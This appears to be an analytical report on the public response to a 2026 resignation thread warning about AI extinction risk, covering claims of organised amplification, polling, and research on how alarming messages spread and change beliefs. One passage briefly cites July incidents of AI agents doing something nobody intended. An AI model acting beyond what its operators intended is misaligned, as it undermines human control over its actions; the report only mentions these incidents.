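paddo thinks the replies made the difference, because earlier leavers had met with silence from their former employers. The timing allows this, since Hubinger answered within hours and most of the views were still to come. It's hard to tell how much he added, because the thread already had a newspaper exclusive and a CNN interview behind it, and the replies came during the same rush.

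Lichtenberg puts more weight on the public mood, particularly the backlash against data centres. Opinion on them had turned negative in February and March. By September, 64% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. People who already distrusted the industry may have been more ready to believe the worst about it. But worrying about electricity bills is very different from fearing extinction, and Sharma's post got little attention even though it appeared just as opinion on data centres was turning. The July break-ins seem to have prepared readers more directly, because they were a recent example of AI agents doing something nobody had intended.

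Lichtenberg also raises the possibility of luck. In what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, and a small early advantage can decide which claim takes off. A true warning can spread this way as easily as a false one, so audience size is no reason to believe Coxon more than Hinton or Sharma.

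### Organic or organised?

Within days, critics on the right argued that activists had staged the whole episode. The best-known version came from the journalist Parker Thayer, whose case PJ Media (2026), a conservative website, set out and endorsed. Thayer started from the *Journal* story that appeared 18 minutes before the thread, which shows that somebody had planned the announcement. The account had few followers and almost no earlier activity. The first three people to repost the thread with a comment did so within 15 minutes, and all three worked for groups that want stricter rules on AI: Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. (Thayer got the names from Grok, the chatbot built into X.)

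Thayer then looked into the funding. In 2022 Coxon received a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures, a foundation of the billionaire Dustin Moskovitz, who also invests in Anthropic and funds AI policy groups. Max Nadeau, who works for another of Moskovitz's organisations, was the 14th person to quote the thread. Meanwhile, Sanders had a bill ready.

Much of this money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and gives large sums to AI safety. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) argues that Coxon belonged to the movement before he joined either company. Goertzel, an AI researcher, thinks Coxon's fear is "heartfelt" but describes the resignation as a well-rehearsed media launch. DataRepublican's *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned* recounts how right-wing accounts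 traced funding to METR and other nonprofits. In October, the Stanford Review pointed out that Encode AI had also given organisational support to the July letter.

Coxon told the *Journal* that he had consulted others who had left AI companies for similar reasons, but that the decision was his own. He said he was surprised by the response, which was "not the sort of thing anyone can manufacture". paddo adds that it is normal for anyone who leaves with a message to arrange an interview in advance, on condition that the newspaper holds it until an agreed time.

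The evidence for a planned launch is good, and Coxon hardly disputes it. The evidence that anyone arranged for the post to spread is much weaker. People who campaign on AI for a living would be the first to comment on such a post even without advance notice. Judging whether 15 minutes is suspicious requires knowing how quickly the same three people comment on other news in their field, and Thayer doesn't make that comparison. A scholarship four years earlier shows a connection but doesn't show that anyone gave instructions. Sanders was already drafting the bill, which could mean that Coxon's timing suited him or only that AI was a busy subject in September.

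The network's history also counts against the theory. Its members had backed the July letter, which over a thousand people in the industry had signed, and had supported books, reports and earlier resignations. If money and contacts could produce 170 million views on demand, they would presumably have done so before. Organisation may have been necessary for the thread's success, since an unknown account with no press would probably have reached few people, but it was clearly not enough.

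People were paid to campaign on both sides of the argument. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* reports that a group called Irreplaceable, launched on 28 August, was offering organisers $2,000 a week to prepare student walkouts at more than 100 colleges. The group named no donors, and one of its strategists also worked for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (November 2026) found that more than 80 influencers had probably taken money over more than a year to promote articles friendly to the AI industry, including attacks on "AI doomers". Most of the posts were not marked as advertisements. Neither investigation connects its campaign to Coxon's thread or to the people who attacked it, but both are a reason not to treat a wave of similar posts on X, on either side, as a measure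 of public opinion.

Another suspicion is that the companies gain from fear. Mistral AI, a French company that competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, accused them of using the recent incidents to promote rules that would stifle competition. In a September survey in France, 49% of people thought that employees who warn of extinction sincerely believe in the danger, and 25% thought the warnings were a marketing ploy, according to Clubic. Among people aged 25 to 34, 34% thought they were a ploy.

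### Reactions in politics

The early reaction crossed party lines. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that Sanders appeared with Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, at a Washington forum in mid-September. Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, called for mandatory safeguards and testing. In Britain, a former Treasury minister proposed an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on "out-of-control" models. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told the European Parliament that if the people developing the technology were clear about the matter, "we should be too".

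Legislation moved more slowly. The House of Representatives was in recess until November, and Trump still favoured fast development. Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September, but it has not become law. The subject also became partisan after Trump used the word "hoax" and conservative writers described the warnings as an operation by Democrats.

### What changed in public opinion

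The most reliable way to measure any rise in concern after 8 September is to compare answers to a question that a pollster asked in the same words before and after that date. Reuters/Ipsos has asked Americans about AI's effect on society since March 2026. In August, 36% called it negative. In a poll that ended on 20 September, 39% did, the highest share so far, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

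Three points is a small change for such a poll. The September survey had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of 3 points. If the August survey had the same margin, the margin for the difference between them is

√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points,

so the true change could be anything from a fall of about one point to a rise of about seven. The result is compatible with no effect at all. It also rules out, with reasonable confidence, the idea that the events of September turned a tenth of the population against AI. Quinnipiac's figure for Americans who expect more harm than good from AI in their daily lives also barely moved between March and September.

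Public attention changed much more than measured opinion did. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown. Traffic to Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI rose more than tenfold to a record, and Soares sold more books on the Wednesday than he usually does in a week. Patrece Lucas, a counsellor in Detroit, sent Coxon's CNN interview to several group chats. A few people agreed, but she told the *Journal* that others "think I'm the weird friend".

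Neither of these polls included a question about extinction, so they could miss a shift in that belief. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Liberals and conservatives barely differed, at 42% and 45%. By 2026 the figure for liberals had risen to 61%, while that for conservatives was 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

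Coxon's thread can't explain a change that took more than three years. In 2025 YouGov was already reporting that more Americans expected AI to affect society badly, and in a survey that YouGov (2026) finished on 2 April, 47% chose "concerned" to describe their feelings about advances in AI. The thread may have added to the gap, since liberals probably heard about it from politicians they liked and conservatives heard the president dismiss it, but comparing 2023 with 2026 doesn't separate that effect from everything that came before.

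The size of the partisan gap also depends on the question. In the Politico poll, people who voted for Trump in 2024 and people who voted against him were equally likely (17%) to say that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, according to The Blaze. Adding those who saw a significant or moderate risk gives 61% on the right and 72% on the left. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI in general very serious in an Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September. General questions include subjects on which the parties have long disagreed, such as the environment. About two-thirds of Democrats, up from half in 2025, and four in ten Republicans are now highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment. Much of the partisan gap may therefore have little to do with fear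 of an AI takeover.

British evidence points the same way but is thinner. YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* in the week of the warnings. Later in September, almost one in four Britons told the pollster Opinium that the warnings had led them to stop using AI or, in most cases, to use it less, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. People are poor judges of why they changed a habit, or whether they did, and mentioning the warnings in the question encourages a concerned answer. In late October half of Britons were still using AI every week, and YouGov concluded in *Britons are concerned about AI* that their worries did not seem to be stopping regular use.

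### Into November

Attention to the post was brief, and its view count on X barely moved after the first week. The argument it set off lasted longer among politicians, companies and campaigners. In November, Amodei published a second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed legislation that included a waiting period before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. In early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech and again demanded a pause, according to *Newsweek*.

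It is much less clear that ordinary voters gave the danger a higher priority. Before September, only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll had ranked AI among their top two issues. The midterm elections of 3 November were a partial test. The newsletter *Transformer* judged afterwards that AI had not seemed to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, many of which were about data centres.

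## Why some alarming accounts are widely shared

Coxon's resignation thread drew well over a hundred times as many views as the one Mrinank Sharma had posted seven months earlier, though both issued warnings when they left Anthropic. Long before AI was a public worry, researchers were asking why some warnings spread much further than others. Most of their evidence comes from nuclear power, food, health and general news, and only a little concerns AI.

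### Amplification and its opposite

In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Kasperson, Renn and colleagues tried to explain why a hazard that technical experts consider minor can cause an enormous public reaction. One of their examples was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. They expected the radiation to kill nobody, yet the accident devastated the plant's owner, brought stricter rules and turned many people against nuclear power.

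In the social amplification of risk framework, society is like a stereo receiver. An event gives off signals, and "stations" such as scientists, news media, campaign groups, public agencies and circles of friends pass them on. Each station discards most of what it receives, strengthens or weakens the rest and adds its own values and symbols. This happens as the information travels and again as people and institutions respond, for instance with protests or new laws. Kasperson (2012), in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, describes the further effects as ripples that can spread far beyond the original event.

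The framework predicts that a warning will grow when several sources repeat it, when its source is prestigious or seems independent, and when it carries strong symbols. It also predicts attenuation, in which the public pays little attention to a risk that experts consider serious. Its 1988 examples were radon in homes, smoking and driving without a seat belt.

The framework fits the events of September 2026 well, since colleagues, reporters and politicians all repeated Coxon's message within days, but it would fit almost any outcome. It counts Sharma's warning as attenuated and Coxon's as amplified, but nobody could have used it to predict either result. Kasperson and colleagues called it a "fledgling conceptual framework" and left open whether it would ever predict specific reactions. An early test, *Social amplification of risk*, used a database of 128 hazard events and concluded that social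 processes strongly shaped the economic and social damage, but that the amount of amplification depended systematically on the kind of hazard.

The idea is also hard to apply to AI. Judging whether the public has amplified a risk requires an expert assessment for comparison, and experts disagree widely about the risk of an AI catastrophe. Kasperson and colleagues rejected the notion of a "true" risk that society then distorts, so in their terms Coxon's warning could be greatly amplified without being exaggerated.

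Warnings can also change as people pass them on. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues in which people passed a message about a controversial subject down a chain, and the perceived risk grew along the way. Similarly, Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction became more alarming when a blogger repeated it.

### Clicking on bad news

The best experimental evidence on negative wording comes from Upworthy, a website known in the early 2010s for its catchy headlines. Its editors wrote several headlines for each story, showed them to different visitors at random and kept the one that drew the most clicks. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) obtained 22,743 of the site's randomised trials and analysed the 12,448 that compared different headlines, which visitors had seen about 205 million times.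 Because each trial used one story and assigned headlines at random, neither the story nor the type of reader can explain a difference in clicks.

In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are proportional, so one more negative word would raise the average click rate from 1.39% to about 1.42%, or roughly one extra click for every 3,000 people who see the headline. That matters to an editor with millions of visitors, but it is too small an effect to make an obscure story famous.

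Robertson and colleagues predicted before seeing the data that words of fear, anger and sadness would all attract clicks, but only sadness words did. Fear words reduced clicks, and anger words had no clear effect. The researchers suggest that this is because clicking is private and sharing is public. People who share an article think about how it will make them look and what group it will associate them with, so an emotion that doesn't attract clicks may still affect sharing.

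Some of the Upworthy data later turned out to be flawed. Matias (2024), who had helped to publish the archive, explains that headlines may not have been randomly assigned in 22% of the tests. The likely cause was a cache, which stores copies of web pages to cope with heavy traffic. It probably showed everyone the same headline for a while and then switched to the next. Robertson's team repeated its analysis without the doubtful tests and got nearly identical results.

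Another team studied pronouns in the same archive and found that headlines with "I", "she" or "they" drew more clicks, while headlines with "we" drew fewer. This gives some support to the idea that first-person accounts have an advantage, though the study looked at single words in headlines, and Shumer's essay was 5,000 words long.

### Sharing bad news

In *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024), Watson, van der Linden and colleagues counted 579 million Facebook and Twitter posts linking to 95,282 articles that the *Daily Mail*, the *Guardian*, *The New York Times* and the *New York Post* published from 2019 to 2021. A program scored the emotional words in each article and labelled it negative if the average score was below zero. After adjusting for features such as date and length, the researchers found that negative articles received 1.91 times as many posts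 as positive ones.

That figure mostly describes Facebook, which supplied about 99% of the posts and had a ratio of 1.98. The ratio was 1.34 on Twitter, now X, where both Shumer and Coxon published. The effect was consistent for politics and for global and local news, but mixed for sport. Negative articles were shared especially often when they were about the newspaper's political opponents. The warnings about AI were not clearly tied to any party in early September, so this partisan effect probably did little to spread them until President Trump called the danger a hoax.

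Upworthy had assigned headlines at random, but Watson and colleagues could not do the same with articles. A report on an earthquake is negative, but people may share it because it is important. *Correlational estimates of language effects are biased and directionally unpredictable* compared ordinary correlations with experimental results in 7,797 Upworthy trials and 153,787 trials from 398 news outlets. The correlations were often misleading, and no one could predict whether they would be too high or too low. The true effect of a negative tone on sharing could therefore be well below 91%, or above it.

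Stanford HAI's *The Data Behind Your Doom Scroll* (2024) describes another large study with similar results, an analysis of nearly 30 million posts by more than 180 news organisations between 2011 and 2020. Brian Knutson, the psychologist who led it, found that negative posts that strongly stirred people up tended to spread furthest. The most partisan outlets published a disproportionate share of these posts, but balanced outlets used more of them as the decade went on.

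Negativity also seems to help posts by public figures more than posts by ordinary users, according to *Negative expressions are shared more on Twitter for public figures*. This is likely because people more readily share negative posts across weak ties, the links between people who barely know each other, and a public figure's followers are mostly strangers. Coxon had few followers when he posted, so his account did not have this advantage at first.

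### Which emotions travel

Negative emotions affect people very differently. In 2012 Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman published a study of which *New York Times* articles reached the newspaper's most-emailed list. Positive articles were more likely to make the list than negative ones, which seems to contradict the later research. Arousal also mattered, and articles that provoked awe, anger or anxiety did well while sad ones did badly. Emailing an article to chosen friends also differs from posting it to an audience of strangers.

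Yifan Yu of the University of Texas and colleagues examined how 387,486 articles spread among almost seven million users of WeChat, a Chinese messaging and social platform. Texas McCombs' *Only Some Emotions Help Posts Go Viral* reports that articles spread more when they contained words of anxiety, love and surprise, and less when they contained words of anger, sadness and joy. Yu thinks this is because readers see anger as a reflex, whereas anxiety suggests to them that the writer has thought about the matter and that sharing the article would be useful. If so, an account from a worried insider would be more likely to spread than one from an angry insider.

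Studies of Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X, found nearly the opposite for anger. In *Higher contagion and weaker ties mean anger spreads faster than joy (2016)*, anger was the most contagious of four emotions. *Weak ties strengthen anger contagion in social media (2020)* found that anger passes more easily than joy between people with weak ties, which lets it spread from one community to others.

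Two differences may account for the conflict. The Weibo researchers sorted posts into joy, anger, disgust and sadness, with no category for anxiety, so they could not compare it with anger. WeChat users mostly share with people they know, and may be embarrassed to send them an angry article. X is closer to Weibo in this respect. The line that AI companies are "gambling with our lives" is both an accusation and a warning, so people might have shared it out of anger as easily as fear. No one has measured which emotion led people to repost Coxon.

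### When fear does not help

Several studies have found that fear and strong emotion make little difference to sharing, or reduce it. *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science* covers 243,567 tweets about research on the virus. Fear was the most common emotion and appeared in 41% of them, but joyful tweets received 25.6% more retweets than tweets with no particular emotion. In *The Association Between Dissemination and Characteristics of Pro-/Anti-COVID-19 Vaccine Messages on Twitter*, each extra point of emotional intensity cut the odds that anyone would share an anti-vaccine tweet by 21.6%, while each extra point for concrete wording raised them by 16.9%. The effect of concrete wording may be relevant to Coxon, who named two companies and a date.

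People's stated willingness to share a message is a poor guide to whether they will share it. In an online experiment, *Sharing health risk messages on social media (2020)*, 214 American volunteers said they were more willing to share messages about a greater threat and messages that explained what to do about it, but the experiment measured only their intentions. By contrast, Cheung-Blunden and Zhou (2025), in *When Fear Backfires*, concluded from two studies that emotionality reduces the online sharing of threatening messages, and they observed a mismatch between people's intentions and their behaviour. Advice on what to do can't be essential, because Coxon's thread had almost none for the general public and drew about twice as many views as Shumer's essay, which was full of it.

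The most detailed evidence against the idea that fear goes viral comes from TikTok. Shin and Chaudhary (2026), in *Fear Doesn't Go Viral, It Lingers*, and their colleagues collected 97,234 videos about food and used a language model to pick out those that create unnecessary fear, such as warnings that a breakfast cereal is poison. Half of the fear videos had 1,033 views or fewer, compared with 2,741 for the others. But the people who did see them shared them more often:

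| Median or estimate | Fear videos | Other videos | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | 1,033 | 2,741 | 0.38 |
| Shares per view | 0.00142 | 0.00061 | 2.32 |
| Shares per view, after adjustment | | | 1.71 |
| Shares per view, videos by the same creator | | | 1.22 |
| Days until half of the comments had arrived | 1.82 | 1.03 | 1.76 |

The third row adjusts for views, length, year and search terms. The fourth row is the strictest comparison because it compares videos by the same creator, and there most of the advantage disappears. Only 1,620 creators had made both kinds of video, so the estimate is rough, but it suggests that much of the difference comes from who makes fear videos rather than the fear itself. The gap in how long discussions lasted also almost disappears in that comparison.

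Comments under fear videos were more often angry (21.9% against 14.0%) and disgusted (26.0% against 16.9%) than comments under other videos, but hardly more afraid. Replies that corrected a health claim were about three times as common under fear videos, and replies that added to the alarm were nine times as common. People seem to have shared and argued about these videos partly because they disagreed with them, which is another reason not to treat a share as agreement.

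Food warnings differ from AI warnings. Shin and Chaudhary defined their category as *unnecessary* fear, so it covers only exaggerated warnings, whereas some alarming accounts of AI have been accurate. Coxon's thread also didn't linger, since it got most of its views almost at once.

### False news and true warnings

Readers sometimes treat a claim's popularity as a sign that it is false. This idea usually comes from a 2018 study in *Science*, in which Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral found that false news on Twitter spread faster than true news. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a review of research on negativity in the media and in psychology, notes that material spreading this way is often new to readers and full of fear or disgust.

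Anger may also make people less careful about sources. PsyPost's *Feeling angry makes people more likely to share news* describes experiments in which researchers prompted students to feel angry or disgusted. The angry students became more willing to share headlines from sources with low credibility, but the disgusted students did not. *Anger makes fake news viral online (2020)* also describes anger as a cause of the spread of false stories.

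None of this means that a widely shared warning is probably false. Suppose that one claim in ten is false and that false claims are twice as likely as true ones to spread widely. Nine of every eleven widely shared claims, or about 82%, would still be true. The Twitter research also relied on stories that fact-checkers had been able to settle. A fact-checker could settle Shumer's claim about what OpenAI's documentation contains, but not a claim that there is a 10% chance of extinction.

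### From share rate to audience

A modest difference in how often people share something can become a large difference in how many see it. Suppose a video gets 1,000 first views, each share brings 800 more views, and new viewers share it at the same rate as the first ones. If s is the number of shares per view, every view leads to 800s further views, each of those leads to 800s more, and so on. The total is

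1,000 × (1 + 800s + (800s)² + …) = 1,000 / (1 − 800s),

as long as 800s is less than 1. The TikTok figures give these results:

| Video | Shares per view | Further views per view | Total views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary food video | 0.00061 | 0.49 | About 1,950 |
| Fear video, at 1.22 times that rate | 0.00074 | 0.60 | About 2,470 |
| Fear video, at 1.71 times that rate | 0.00104 | 0.83 | About 6,040 |
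| Fear video, at the unadjusted median rate | 0.00142 | 1.14 | No limit |

Raising the share rate by 71% triples the audience because the extra viewers also share the video. A small change in the share rate has a larger effect as 800s, the average number of new viewers each viewer brings in, approaches 1. Above 1, the video never stops spreading. This may be why two similar posts can reach audiences of very different sizes.

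The last row also shows that the model is wrong, because it predicts endless growth for the typical fear video, which actually had about 1,000 views. One reason is that the figure of 800 is invented. In practice, a share by a senator brings far more views than a share by someone with 20 followers. Audiences also run out, as the people most interested in a subject see the video first and later viewers are less likely to pass it on.

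Platform ranking is a bigger problem for the model. TikTok's feed shows people videos whether or not they follow the creator, so the platform largely decides how many first views a video gets. With an adjusted share rate of 1.71, the model reproduces the actual gap in views only if the fear video starts with about 120 views for every 1,000 that the ordinary one receives. Shin and Chaudhary had no data on creators' followings or on whom the feed showed each video to, so they can't say why fear videos start so far behind.

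If a platform's ranking treats early shares as a sign of interest, each share also brings the post to people who don't follow the sharer. Shin and Chaudhary suggest that discussion of fear videos lasts longer because the feed may keep showing old videos that people shared often. Watson and colleagues speculate that Facebook's ranking promotes negative articles more than Twitter's did, which would help explain the gap between 98% and 34%, although they also collected the data from the two platforms in different ways. The companies could test these explanations, since they know what each user saw and when, but outside researchers generally don't have those records.

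The model has the same weakness when applied to AI warnings. Sharma's post had a much higher repost rate than Coxon's thread, so it should have spread further based on share rate alone, but it did not.

### Press coverage, and posts about AI

News coverage can add first views at any point. Suppose a television report sends 100,000 people to the ordinary food video in the example. Even with its low share rate, the video would end up with about 197,000 views, more than 30 times the total for the fear video, which has a higher share rate. Coxon's thread had press coverage from the start, so its view count is weak evidence of how it would have spread without that coverage.

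Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026), in *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, tried to separate these two routes for an AI story. They followed 17 communities on Bluesky, a social network similar to X, through the excitement over DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that its makers said rivalled the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. Six communities were interested in AI in some way, including activists for and against it, and the other eleven were academic fields. In their model, the rate at which a person who has not yet posted about DeepSeek starts to do so is

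βe + μ,

where e is the number of accounts the person follows that are currently posting about it, β is the influence of each of those accounts, and μ is the effect of everything else, such as news reports. To estimate μ, the researchers looked at people who started posting although nobody they followed in the group was doing so.

From β and the pattern of who follows whom, the researchers calculated a reproduction number like the one for an infectious disease. Above 1, a subject can keep growing through follows alone, and below 1 it dies out unless outside news revives it. Among the eleven communities with enough data, the number's peak ranged from 0.74 for geneticists to 1.81 for pro-AI activists. The direct response to outside news varied far more, from 19 to 505 times its normal level, and had little relation to the reproduction number. Economists, for example, reacted very strongly to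 the news but passed the subject on only weakly among themselves.

The timing of the posts is perhaps the most useful result for understanding AI news. When DeepSeek released the model on 20 January 2025, only the groups closest to AI posted slightly more. Most of the others stayed quiet until 27 January, when DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT in Apple's US store and Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value in a day. The model had not changed that week, but people outside the field now had a story about money and popularity that they could follow.

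Pro-AI and anti-AI activists on Bluesky responded almost equally to outside news about DeepSeek, at about 110 times their normal rate. The subject then spread much better among the enthusiasts, with a reproduction number of 1.81 against 1.08 for the opponents. The researchers counted every post that mentioned DeepSeek and did not measure its tone, so this does not show that excitement about AI spreads better than alarm. A new AI model may give enthusiasts more to talk about. The two groups were also small, with 349 and 588 accounts, and the enthusiasts were better connected with one another. The study's model counts posts that people saw in a feed or from accounts outside the groups as outside news, so it probably understates how much of the spread happened on Bluesky itself.

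There is little other research on how posts about AI spread. Omeonga wa Kayembe (2025), in *Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI*, sorted 157 YouTube videos about AI by theme and found both fascination and anxiety, but did not compare how widely the videos spread. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Anxious but Posting* reports that people post more about a subject when they are anxious about it and when they feel well informed about it. In Quinnipiac's March poll, the Americans who felt they knew a great deal about AI were the most likely to be very concerned, but they were also more excited than average. If the Stanford findings apply to AI, the people who write about it online are probably more worried than the public as a whole.

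### What nobody has tested

There is some evidence that negativity, arousal and novelty each help stories spread, but it comes from subjects other than AI. The evidence on novelty is the most indirect. Surprise helped articles spread on WeChat, and readers clicked on Upworthy's headlines less as the site aged. A one-standard-deviation increase in the site's age cut the odds of a click by about 27%, while a one-standard-deviation increase in negative words raised them by 1.5%. Robertson and colleagues suspect that readers got used to the style, though the site's audience may also have changed. If readers also get used to warnings about AI, the next researcher to resign in public should expect a smaller audience than Coxon had.

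Commentators have also credited the success of AI warnings to features that no researcher has tested on sharing:

- **Insider status:** the writer works, or worked, where the technology is made, and readers assume that they have seen something others have not.
- **Admission against interest:** the warning costs the writer something or harms their own side, as when Hubinger, still employed at Anthropic, agreed that AI could kill everyone.
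- **Personal stakes:** the writer has something at risk, such as Coxon's unvested shares or Shumer's worry for his family.

All three are plausible. Kasperson and colleagues thought an independent scientist was more likely to get attention than a press release from the nuclear industry, and someone who has just left a company has inside knowledge and some independence from it. But the three usually occur together, so it is hard to attribute an account's spread to any one of them. Coxon had all three, but so, to a large extent, did people whose warnings got little attention, including Jan Leike, a far more senior insider.

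Anyone who studies only the accounts that went viral will find these features in nearly all of them and may conclude that they caused the success. A fair comparison would include every public resignation from an AI company, even those that few people noticed, and ask whether the successful ones differed. A better test would be an experiment in which researchers randomly attributed the same warning about AI to a former employee, a current employee, a professor or nobody in particular, then recorded how often people actually shared it. Varying whether the writer had given up money would separate the effect of that sacrifice from the effect of inside knowledge. Upworthy compared headlines in more than 12,000 randomised trials in little over two years, so the method is practical, but it needs a platform or publisher willing to run it.

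## What alarming messages do to people's beliefs: experiments

Researchers have shown people warnings about AI and then asked for their views, to learn how the warnings affect beliefs, which view counts don't measure. The most informative of these studies are randomised experiments.

### What random assignment adds and what it costs

When chance decides who reads a warning, the readers and the others differ only by luck, which a poll can't guarantee. A clear gap between their average answers afterwards must therefore come from the warning. The margin of error for that gap is about

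1.96 × s × √(2/n),

where s is the standard deviation of the answers (how widely they are spread) and n is the number of people in each group. On a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.2, the margin is about 0.12 points with 750 people per group and 0.7 points with 22. Small experiments therefore miss all but very large effects.

These experiments are less realistic than studies of everyday exposure. Participants are usually paid to read a few paragraphs or headlines, and they answer questions minutes later. In ordinary life they might have scrolled past the same text, or heard its message for weeks from friends and television while politicians disputed it. Some participants also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. These experiments probably overstate the effect of one post seen briefly on a phone, and they may understate the effect of a month of coverage.

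### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article that defends discussing the larger danger, quotes the editorial as typical of a common complaint that fear of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased software and misinformation.

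*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. The talk is supposed to have effects such as more hype and investment in AI, and those effects are supposed to cause the distraction. Each step needs its own evidence. Hype did grow, for example, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. It brought in money, and the rush of development then made more people afraid.

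Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings that AI could cause extinction distract individual readers from its present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. One group saw five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity, a second saw five about its present harms, a third saw five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

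Participants then rated what AI is capable of causing, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows the difference in ratings between people who saw the extinction headlines and those who saw none.

| What people rated | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28 | Not asked | +0.25 |
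| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The extinction headlines raised belief in catastrophe by about a quarter of a point, equivalent to one person in four moving up one point and the rest not changing. Concern about present harms mostly rose a little too. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses. Even if all of them were false, about three would pass the usual significance test by chance, so they adjusted their results for the number of tests. After the adjustment, only the two figures from the first experiment and the +0.25 from the third were statistically significant.

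Only the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment supports the distraction claim, and it narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. The third experiment had more participants and didn't reproduce it. Judging by the third experiment's p-value, the true change there was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4, so a slight distraction effect is possible but one large enough to matter is unlikely.

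Participants in every group rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe. The title of the University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, overstates this finding. The main questions were about likelihood and impact, not alarm, and participants rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance will rate it as less likely than biased software, which already exists, but may still find extinction more frightening.

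The experiments also can't show whether talk of extinction distracts institutions, which have limited staff and money to divide among different dangers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, distinguishes this from distracting individuals and treats the effect on funding and regulation as an open question. Critics who meant that politicians and funders would lose interest in present harms could therefore accept all of Hoes and Gilardi's findings.

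### Do concrete harms move people more than extinction?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners who want people to act should talk about jobs and children rather than extinction. They think people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle with dangers nobody has experienced.

In October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction ranked last overall and last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

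The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they are open about their goal, which the Centre's *From catastrophic to concrete* describes as public pressure for rules on AI. This gives them a reason to hope that some message mobilises people, but little reason to want the extinction message to fail. They expect their conclusion to surprise the AI safety community, whose members mostly came to the subject through the extinction argument.

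The bigger problem is that the advice goes beyond what the rankings show. For each question, people picked one message as most compelling and one as least compelling. If a message's score is its "most" picks minus its "least" picks, the 18 scores must add up to zero, so some will be negative even if all 18 messages are persuasive. Everyone in the study saw messages, so there was no comparison group, and the researchers didn't record whether anyone signed or wrote anything. Three messages per theme are also very few. The mental health theme did badly largely because of one odd sentence about an AI therapist, and without it the theme's score was about zero. Two better sentences about extinction might have moved that theme up as well.

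Hoes and Gilardi's results are also evidence against the idea that people simply reject messages about extinction, since their participants became more concerned after only five headlines. The events of September 2026 are further evidence against it, because a blunt warning of death drew more attention than any earlier message about jobs.

A much larger experiment found that warnings about jobs mostly did not mobilise people. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in the weeks before the US election of November 2024. Some read a statement by a fictional politician that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about the economic effects of AI and automation, and the rest read no statement. Those who read one had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing, which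 confirmed that they had taken it in.

Among people who read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement, a warning about jobs, raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and made people much more likely to mention job losses as the reason. The balanced statement raised it by 4 points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The researchers then offered three real Change.org petitions. The pessimistic statement had no significant effect on whether people said they would sign one, and the other two statements reduced willingness by about 3 points.

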